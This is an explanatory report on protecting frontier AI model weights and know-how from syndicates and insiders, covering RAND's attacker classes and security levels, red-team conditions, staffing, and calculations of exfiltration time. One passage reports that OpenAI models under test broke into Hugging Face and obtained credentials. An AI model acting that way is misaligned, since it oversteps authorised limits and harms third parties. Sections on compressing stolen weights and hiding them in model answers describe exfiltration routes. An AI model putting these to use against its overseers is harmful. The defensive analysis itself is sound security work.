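# Defending frontier AI against well-resourced non-state attackers: red teams, threat hunting and round-the-clock incident response

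## What is being defended, and against whom

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Criminal syndicates, skilled hacker groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and a company's own staff might try to steal a copy. These are well-resourced non-state attackers, meaning that they have money, skill and time, but no government runs them. Companies guard against them with preventive measures such as access limits and software updates. Because prevention sometimes fails, companies can also hire teams to attack their own systems, search for intruders that no alarm has revealed, and keep responders on duty at all hours.

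### What an attacker could take

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It concentrated on weights because they contain the result of everything expensive that goes into a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a finished model for a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), but may be able to infer that from the weights. The prices are more than two years old, but the argument depends only on the gap between them.

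Algorithmic know-how is a different kind of target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, whereas stolen weights provide one model that is ready to run. But the method is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal syndicate would more likely sell it than use it. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because an employee can reveal an idea in conversation, while frontier weights are terabytes of data.

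Attackers mostly want credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens) as a way to reach the other targets, though criminals can also sell them. Control of the company's computing clusters could be a route to other targets or the goal itself. An intruder with that control might demand a ransom, tamper with a model in training, or run the model on the company's own machines. In the last case the weights stay on those machines, so a defence that only monitors outgoing data would miss the abuse.

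### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password or rebuild a hijacked cluster. The thief takes a copy, so nothing appears to be missing. The developer monitors only use through its own service, so it cannot see how the thief uses the copy. Refusals trained into the model also offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

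Openly released models show how little control anyone has once a model has been distributed. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA adds that people who run a model on their own hardware are harder to monitor. A thief could also use BitTorrent to distribute a stolen model.

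Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that if a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer has built a better one. He accepted that stolen weights lose value quickly in economic competition between countries, because better models soon replace them, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage.

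### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by operational capacity (OC), a rough scale of people, time, money and existing access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes in 2026.

| Class | RAND's name for it | Upper end of the class | Who operates this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
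| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual hackers; hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
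| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

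The classes describe operations more than organisations. A capable hacker group that makes opportunistic attacks on many companies at once belongs in OC2. When the same group spends months attacking one AI company, the operation is OC3. Nevo expects attackers at this level to start having zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. He also expects them to try to stay hidden while they take over more of the network.

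The budget ceiling rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. A state's other advantages mostly cannot be bought: legal cover for its hackers, the power to intercept communications, and spies who can target people and buildings. States can also hoard zero-days. Nevo thinks several layers of defence work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but much less well against one with fifty or a hundred. RAND's experts considered 38 methods of attack and judged eight of them likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares for syndicates can therefore set aside some exotic methods, as long as it does not claim to be safe from states.

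RAND puts disgruntled researchers in the same class as ransomware gangs because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Nevo adds that both get past the first line of defence, the gang because it has zero-days and the researcher because he already works there. An outsider who takes over an employee's account also looks much like an insider from then on. The grouping makes sense for budgeting but is riskier as a guide to testing, since a company could do well against outside hackers and still be helpless against an employee who misuses his legitimate permissions.

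Nevo illustrates the insider problem by supposing that 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is then 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance that at least one is not. The 98% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that each person's trustworthiness is independent of the others'. Even so, the example shows why cutting the number of people with access can matter more than vetting them a little better.

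Non-state attackers also make up most of the everyday workload. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Google's Mandiant consultants responded in 2024 to almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones. The figure covers Mandiant's caseload, not AI companies in particular, and doesn't account for the damage each intrusion did. RAND's boundaries may also shift as attackers use AI. Unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* (2026) said AI models did in hours what would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks.

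### One intrusion, from entry to theft

Nevo's typical case begins when an employee opens a message or visits a website, and the attacker's code then runs on the employee's computer. Browsers and mail programs should stop this, so the attacker needs a flaw in one of them or a mistake by the employee. Prevention is most likely to work at this stage, through prompt updates, mail filters and logins that require a physical security key. If prevention fails and an alert fires, responders can disconnect the one laptop from the network with little disruption. If no alert fires, a threat hunter may later find the unfamiliar program in the laptop's records.

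From the laptop, the attacker moves to the company's servers and collects passwords and permissions along the way, which security specialists call lateral movement. To prevent this, the company can require separate permission for each step. But an attacker with a real employee's password can look like that employee at work, and alarms designed to detect malicious software may not go off. A person reading the logs can notice that an engineer's account accessed forty machines in one night and ask why. Response is also harder at this stage, because responders have to find every account and machine the intruder controls before they act. If they miss one, the intruder can use it to get back in.

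Finally, the attacker reaches the storage that holds the weights, copies them and moves the copy out of the company's systems, a step called exfiltration. RAND regards the size of frontier models as a help to defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a document. The company can limit how much data leaves the storage, hunters can look for unusual transfers or half-assembled copies, and responders can cut the connection while the transfer runs. Once it has finished, responders can work out what the attacker took and close the way in, but they cannot get the copy back.

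A researcher with permission to read the weights starts near the end of this sequence and may not need malicious code or lateral movement. Defenders would then have only the copying and exfiltration to detect.

Nevo's general remedy is defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that the failure of one is not enough to let an attacker in. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three barriers, and the chances are independent, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand. Real barriers are seldom independent, because one administrator's password may open several of them.

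### How testing, hunting and response feed each other

A penetration test looks for exploitable weaknesses in a defined system, such as a login service, and usually doesn't test whether the defenders notice. A red team attacks the whole organisation as a given adversary would, to test prevention, detection and response together. The two exercises can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. A penetration test may find ten flaws in a system even though its defenders would have caught anyone using them. A red team may get in through a single flaw and go unnoticed for a month.

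The defenders' security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches alerts and begins the response. Many of its alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers, raises alerts and can isolate a machine. Incident response means confirming, containing, removing and investigating an intrusion. Threat hunting means searching logs and machines for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

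Suppose a red team copies data out through the company's backup service and nobody notices. The exercise has exposed a blind spot, but it doesn't show whether a real intruder has already used the same route. Threat hunters can check, if the company kept logs from that time. Engineers then write an alert for the pattern, so that the next time someone uses the route, at any hour, the SOC is alerted and the responders take over. If any of these steps is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, an alert about a transfer that finishes on Saturday is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday.

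The SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019, shows how much one good clue can help investigators. Attackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed them. By Nevo's account, the malicious program stayed inactive for about two weeks and then disguised its messages as ordinary SolarWinds traffic. The dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery, was about 14 months. Then FireEye, a security firm and itself a victim, noticed suspicious activity, and once investigators knew what to look for, they began to find it in many places. This was a state operation, above OC3, so the 14 months are a poor guide to how long a syndicate would go undetected.

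### What a quiet year proves

A company that detects no theft all year may have good defences, or it may have missed the theft. A short calculation shows how much depends on its ability to detect one. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the evidence, that someone stole the weights during the year, and *d* the chance that the company would have noticed. After a year without a detection, the chance that a theft took place anyway is

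*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 10%, purely for illustration, and a company would notice nine thefts in ten, a quiet year lowers the chance to about 1%. For a company that would notice only one in ten, a quiet year barely lowers it, to about 9%. The two companies have identical incident records, so someone has to estimate *d* by other means to tell them apart. Exercises are the most direct way to do this, though a red team's results apply to real thieves only as far as the team behaves like them.

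The public record is also incomplete. National-security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Nevo thinks outsiders understand OC3 attackers better than they understand these state attackers, but less well than they understand amateurs. Motive probably also affects which attacks become known, since a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim, while an industrial spy has reason to stay hidden.

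In his 2024 interview, Nevo named two publicly known cases in which the weights of a capable model had leaked. Nobody had to break in to get either model, and he counted neither case as the kind of theft that the RAND study is about. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked and already planned to release it. Mistral's Miqu leaked in 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer.

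It is uncertain whether his count still holds in October 2026, but the year's best-known breach at an AI company does not contradict it. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and company credentials but did not mention stolen weights.

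## Expert judgement: RAND's benchmark for stopping syndicates and insiders

The public record contains too few thefts of model weights to show which defences prevent them, so RAND relied on expert judgement. Its 2024 report sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and lists the measures a company would need to reach each level. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" attackers in the third class, OC3, such as criminal syndicates and insiders. The measures for SL3 include hired red teams, searches for signs of intrusion and, carried over from SL2, incident responders on call at all hours.

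### How opinions became security levels

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were national-security officials, six came from the information-security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The company staff knew the systems first-hand, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the report recommended. Two insider-threat specialists is a small number, given that RAND names insiders in the title of the OC3 class.

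RAND drew its list of 38 attack methods from published sources and the experts. A method qualified if RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Some of the documented cases were ordinary attacks that used old flaws. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws identified in 2010 to 2012 to attack systems between 2015 and 2018, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

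Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Scores run from 1, meaning a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than an average.

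RAND used the scores to assign each measure to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it guards against. Bribing an employee, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against bribery belong in SL3. Getting an accomplice hired scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences aimed specifically at planted applicants start at SL4. RAND also revised the lists with the experts to allow for measures that work together and for the need for several barriers.

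The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 security, except that an attack aimed at a particular defence is scored as if the victim has that defence. The 4 for bribery therefore applies to a company with basic passwords, antivirus software and perhaps a one-person security team. RAND did not rescore the attacks against a company with the SL3 measures, so the scores do not give the odds facing a well-defended company. They are useful for deciding which attacks deserve a defence, but not for estimating how much the defence lowers the odds.

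The cut-off is also fairly generous to attackers, because it treats a method with a score of 1 as infeasible even though its chance of success may be as high as 20%. If a syndicate tried three such methods against a weakly defended company, each with an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would work about half the time. That would be only a step towards stealing the weights, but a company should not ignore a method because it is rated infeasible.

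### What SL3 asks of a company

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 must also meet every requirement of SL1 and SL2. SL3's additional requirements follow from the assumption that attackers will have access or abilities the company did not expect. Attackers may be employees, have zero-days, or have spent longer studying the system than its developers did. The company therefore cannot rely on finding every flaw. It has to reduce the number of places where a flaw would matter, which security specialists call reducing the attack surface.

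RAND's benchmark requires developers to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. Even authorised staff cannot read the files directly. They work through software that makes copying difficult, in an environment that limits how much data can leave, or on an isolated network in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that many existing practices, including the use of popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, would break these rules, so researchers would have to change their tools.

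RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights in the output-limited environment, 50 work with them on the isolated network, and 20 make copies. Nevo's hypothetical calculation put the chance of at least one untrustworthy person among 50 at nearly two-thirds. The same assumptions give 87% for 100 people and 33% for 20. Even the tightest limit leaves a large risk, so it makes sense to restrict what each person can do as well as how many have access. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

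Several other measures make it harder for one person, or one stolen account, to do much damage. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. Access permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Critical software updates must reach employees' devices within two days and production systems within seven, compared with two weeks at SL1, or a month in difficult cases. Personal devices must meet the company's security rules or stay off its network, which addresses the kind of weakness that let intruders into LastPass.

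To detect intruders, the company manually reviews a sample of people's interactions with the weights and uses software to look for unusual traffic, such as a jump in the volume of data or a connection that stays open for a long time. It also keeps a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights and frequently compares the running copies with it. A mismatch may reveal tampering or a mistake that has weakened the system. This check would not catch an employee who misuses his normal permissions without changing any software.

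The benchmark does not mention threat hunting by name. The closest item is compromise assessment, which RAND says should be frequent at SL3 but does not define. A company that runs an automated scan every three months and one that employs full-time hunters could therefore both say they do frequent compromise assessments. SL3 also includes honeypots, although many of the experts thought them ineffective. At SL4, compromise assessment becomes continuous and covers every server and employee device with access to the weights. RAND gives Mandiant and CrowdStrike as examples of security firms that could do it.

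### The insider programme and the two layers

Every employee undergoes a background check, and those with access to weights or other sensitive systems are extensively screened every six months. The company tells staff that it monitors interactions with the weights, which it hopes will deter insiders, and RAND suggests having staff sign a statement about the consequences of a breach. The company also trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. To support this training, RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest.

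That figure supports training colleagues to report concerns, but it also means that in about 60% of the cases the study recorded no such warning. The sample also includes only people who were convicted, and employees who never aroused suspicion may be more common among those who got away with it. A company therefore needs technical limits that work even when an employee seems normal to colleagues.

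SL3 also requires two independent security layers. RAND defines a layer as independent if the company believes it would hold after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. A company might count software that blocks the release of the weights as one layer and a separate restriction on outgoing data as the other. The requirement is meant to guard against attackers who have an occasional zero-day or an unforeseen method.

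### Six conditions for the hired attackers

At SL2, an accredited outside firm must review and penetration-test the system before the company considers it secure. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing by the company's own security team, tests of physical access to its buildings, and what RAND calls advanced red-teaming. RAND sets six conditions for advanced red-teaming. It explains some of them, and the rest follow from the kind of attacker the red team has to imitate.

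| Condition | What it involves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elite external team | People with a record of finding and exploiting flaws, often from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days | A weaker team would show only that the company can stop weaker attackers |
| Substantial funding | Enough money to carry out complicated attacks | An OC3 operation may have $1 million and several months |
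| Access to design and code | The system's plans and source code | Real attackers may study a target for far longer than an exercise lasts |
| Employee credentials | A working staff account | The team can test what an insider, or someone who has taken over an insider's account, could do |
| Expanded access on request | Any access or information that helps to test another part of the system | A strong outer barrier would otherwise leave the inner ones untested |
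| Attention to the weights and authentication | A focus on the interface to the weights and the login system that protects it | The team might otherwise spend its time on flaws that lead nowhere near the weights |

Reviewers and red teams test each security layer separately, and RAND counts a failure in any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security. A system with a broken inner layer would therefore fail even if no attacker had yet got past the outer one.

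But RAND does not specify how often the exercise should take place or how much funding counts as substantial. It also does not require the company to keep its defenders unaware of the exercise, or to record whether and how quickly they notice it. A company could meet all six conditions by searching very thoroughly for flaws and still learn little about whether its security operations centre would catch an intruder at night.

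A red team given employee credentials can test what a dishonest researcher's permissions would let him do. It can't test whether screening would have kept him out or whether his colleagues would have reported him, because the tester is a hired professional whom no one there has worked with.

The red team is itself a security risk, since it ends up with the company's designs, code and working passwords. RAND requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the company, and by that rule the red team's systems need checking before the team starts work. SL3 also bars outside services from the weights, which is hard to reconcile with giving the team any access it asks for. The team could instead try to steal a dummy file of the same size, stored and protected in the same way.

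### People on duty

RAND's benchmark first requires round-the-clock response at SL2, one level below the level designed for syndicates. At SL1, the security team can be one person able to handle a rudimentary breach. SL2 calls for a qualified team, in-house or hired, that is on call 24/7 and has agreed procedures and enough money to act quickly. A frontier company that lacks this does not meet the standard for stopping lone professional hackers, let alone syndicates.

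However, RAND does not require anyone to be awake and reading alerts at every hour. An on-call responder asleep at home depends on an alert to wake him, and on a person or system to decide that the alert is serious. A company could therefore meet the SL2 requirement and still lose time between an alarm and the first human decision.

SL3 raises the size of the security team to at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. The 5% figure is the larger one for companies with more than 480 employees, so a company of 1,000 would need 50 security staff. RAND does not explain how it arrived at either figure. A team of 24 would probably be tight. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included. Keeping two people on watch at all times would therefore take ten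 of the 24, leaving 14 to cover hunting, penetration testing, software updates, the insider programme and everything else. Hiring an outside firm to watch at night would ease this, but it would also give another supplier a view of the company's systems.

The SL3 team as a whole must have experience from several leading organisations, and at least one member must have worked hands-on, in attack or defence, with operations at the level of a capable state. A single member with that background offers little protection if an intrusion happens while they are away.

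To meet SL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies, a company needs about 100 security staff, including at least ten with that kind of experience, and people who can discover zero-days of worldwide importance. Its red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Testing also becomes partly automatic, with software inside the protected area constantly trying to copy itself and contact an internet address. A human team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out. The company needs four independent layers instead of two.

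### What "likely thwart" promises over time

RAND puts no number on "likely". Suppose, for illustration, that it means that each OC3 operation has a 90% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − 0.9^*n*.

A company that exactly met this standard would have a 10% chance of losing its weights over one attempt, 41% over five and 65% over ten. Keeping the risk over ten attempts to 10% would require each attempt to fail about 99% of the time. RAND warns in its notes on the feasibility scores that the combined chance of success is higher when many attempts are likely.

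An attempt here means a whole OC3 operation, not a single fraudulent email. RAND does not estimate how many such operations a frontier AI company faces in a year, so its report alone is not enough to turn the formula into a forecast. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. If all ten groups depend on the same hidden flaw, they may all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one theft stays nearer to 10%. However, attackers who fail can learn from the attempt and try again.

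Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, but only if they notice them. A company that discovers how a syndicate got as far as an engineer's laptop can close that route before the next group tries it. This is one reason hunting and investigation are valuable even when the first barrier holds.

### How far to trust the experts

The experts agreed much more about stopping OC1 to OC3 attackers than about stopping states. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed modestly over SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter or looser and others wanted to change by adding or removing a few measures. Above SL3, they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

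This agreement is some evidence for the scores. Criminal intrusions are common and security firms investigate many of them, so an expert with mistaken ideas about syndicates has a fair chance of finding out. But the method may have made the experts look more united than they were. They saw RAND's tentative scores before suggesting changes, which tends to pull opinions towards those scores, and they discussed the scores with each other in workshops. Many of them probably also learned about attackers from the same published incidents, in which case their 32 judgements are not fully independent.

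The experts were also more confident about which measures belong on the list than about which matter most, and RAND reports that their views on the latter varied significantly. A company that has put nine-tenths of SL3 in place therefore cannot tell from the benchmark whether the missing tenth is minor or would let an attacker in. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

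The scores are approximate even by RAND's own account. In one chapter, RAND counts eight methods as feasible for states but not for non-state attackers, while in its summary of contributions it counts "about a dozen". The scores also reflect what was feasible in 2024. If AI tools have since made a method workable for a lone professional, its OC2 score rises above 1 and the rule moves the matching defence from SL3 down to SL2. The levels can therefore go out of date even if the experts judged correctly at the time.

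RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report, calls the benchmark systems preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company that announces it has reached SL3 is therefore describing the measures it has taken, which doesn't establish that they would stop a syndicate.

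The most direct test of SL3 would be to compare the number of thefts at companies that have its measures with the number at similar companies that don't. RAND instead based its levels on attack cases, guidance documents and opinion. Such a comparison would be hard because there are few frontier companies, thefts of weights seem to be rare, and the companies with the weakest detection would report the fewest. For now, SL3 is better evidence of what informed people think a company needs than of how safe those measures would make it.

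### Extending the method to know-how

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to algorithmic know-how. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Only one had expertise in AI research, and three specialised in human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and other ways of getting secrets through people. The list of attack methods grew from 38 to 44, with additions including former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and looking over someone's shoulder.

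The scoring improved on 2024 by having experts judge the defences as well as the attacks. The researchers compared the two to find levels that were too weak or too strong. However, the workshop judgements were yes-or-no answers that the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score produced this way may show that most experts think an attack is feasible, not that it would usually work.

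The experts worried most about people. They thought even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and social engineering (tricking staff into helping), because these methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information they need, as the main principle of defence. Their third level, intended for the same OC3 attackers as SL3, formalises this with named compartments, access lists for each one, and monitoring of information that moves between them. It also bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research, adds random checks on employees, and uses software that flags departures from a person's usual behaviour.

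These measures add to the protection for weights, though a company may choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The researchers expect the first two levels to cause little inconvenience and the third to start interfering with daily work. Experts disagreed about how much disruption was worthwhile at the higher levels. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states.

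Red teams, hunters and responders can do less to protect know-how than to protect weights. A red team can test whether an outsider can reach the code repository, and hunters can look for employees who download documents from projects they don't work on. But when a researcher shares know-how in conversation, hunters have no log to search and responders have no connection to cut. Compartmentalizing projects at least limits how much any one researcher can reveal.

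## Calculation: how long a theft takes and how fast defenders must act

RAND's benchmark lists the measures a company should have in place but sets no deadline for stopping an intruder. A company can estimate that deadline because model weights are large files and the company's network connections can carry only a limited amount of data per second.

### The time condition

A defence succeeds when the attacker needs more time to reach the goal than the defenders need to notice and stop the attack:

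time remaining to the goal > time to detect + time to contain.

The time available to defenders starts when the attacker does something they could notice, such as running malicious code on an engineer's laptop. The attacker still has to get from the laptop to the weights and send them out, which may take days or weeks. If nobody notices anything until the copy starts to leave, defenders have only as long as the transfer takes. Responders who need three hours would probably stop the theft after an alarm from the laptop, but might be far too late if the first alarm came from the outgoing connection.

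The condition comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau, who set it out in *Time-based security explained* (1998). He was arguing against "fortress mentality", the belief that a high enough wall keeps attackers out. He thought a company could measure how long it takes to detect an attack and react, but nobody could measure how long a firewall will hold. Elsewhere he gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm takes one second to go off and the police take two minutes to arrive, the robbers have 121 seconds.

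Model weights are partly an exception to his complaint about walls, because their size gives the defender some protection time that a company can calculate.

### Transfer time and outbound limits

The transfer takes

*T* = *S* / *r*,

where *S* is the effective size of the weights, meaning the smallest amount of data that would give the thief a useful model, and *r* is the rate at which the thief can send data out.

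A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry that out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Within that time, someone would have to see the alert, decide that it is real and cut the connection. An on-call responder woken at home would barely have logged in. Defenders therefore have to detect the intrusion before the transfer begins, unless software cuts the connection automatically.

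Defenders can instead slow the connection down. RAND's example for SL3's output-limited environment is a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 50 GB a month and would need 20 months to take the full terabyte. A dishonest researcher with one account would need 83 years.

But the thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that 4 bits of each weight are enough, because 4-bit versions of models perform decently. It also says that a portion of the weights, such as a quarter, might already provide dangerous capabilities. At 4 bits per weight, the terabyte shrinks to 250 GB, and a quarter of that is 62.5 GB. Stealing 62.5 GB at 50 GB a month takes just over five weeks.

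RAND's example figures also conflict. The quotas add up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, while RAND's example of a limit for the same environment is less than 1% a year, or less than 10 GB. The two figures agree only if the model is larger than 60 TB. If each of the 100 people RAND would allow into this environment had a quota of 1 GB a month, the five weeks would shrink to 19 days. A company should therefore base its quotas on how much time its responders need.

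A monthly quota also doesn't limit how fast data can leave. RAND would let researchers use their quotas as they wish, so a thief with all 50 accounts might send 50 GB on the last day of one month and the remaining 12.5 GB the next morning. Another of RAND's examples, a server that releases at most 400 KB an hour, avoids this problem. It would release about 3.5 GB a year, well within the 1% limit.

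| Outbound limit | Full model, 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | A quarter of that, 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 5% of full size a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1% of full size a year | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

The 5% row is RAND's example for SL4. At that level, the limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables with limited capacity. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also call for a physical cap in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for stopping the most capable states. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media. They value the cap because it holds even when nobody detects the attempt. It works only if the model is much larger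 than the outputs the company needs to send, and it may make training one model across several sites infeasible. A company doesn't need the whole standard to defend against syndicates, but the cap would slow them as much as it slows a state.

### How small a useful copy can be

Companies that compress a model usually want it to run fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the stolen file could be if the thief accepted this damage. They compressed small open models, retrained them and compared their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

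The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, it scored 54.9 after repair, compared with 56.5 before compression. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights that received the same training scored 25.6, so the compressed copy must have preserved most of the model's capability.

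The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, although its repair used only 50 million tokens. At 3 bits per weight it scored 65.5. Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not run full evaluations of the compressed model. A multiple-choice test may also miss damage to a model's ability to do longer tasks, such as writing and debugging a program.

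A fourteenth of a 1 TB model is about 72 GB, close to the 62.5 GB implied by RAND's assumptions. Defenders could reasonably start from a sixteenth of the file size when they set limits, then allow a margin for better compression. Brown and colleagues assume 32-fold compression in their risk calculation, which would cut the time a theft takes under RAND's quotas from five weeks to 19 days.

They also tested three ways of changing the weights to hinder a thief. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer that takes little computation, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

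They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less than the billion tokens they used to repair a stolen copy, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark also doesn't stop a theft, and it helps an investigation only if the stolen weights turn up somewhere the company can inspect them.

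### Theft through the model's own answers

A company cannot put such tight limits on the servers that answer its customers, but Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping their total output at a level that still allows normal use. Even an attacker in full control of the servers might then be unable to get the weights out. The proposal's core assumption, stated in a reply to the post, is that the data a company normally sends out is similar in scale to the weights of its most capable model.

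Brown and colleagues calculate the risk for a thief who already controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts he has set up. The theft takes

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

days, where *M* is the size of the model, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the data each user receives in a day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

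The formulas give the results below, assuming a 3.6 TB model, a 0.1% chance of detection each day, and the upper limits of 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer available for hidden data.

| What each user receives daily | Time, full model | Time, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success, full model | Chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
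| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

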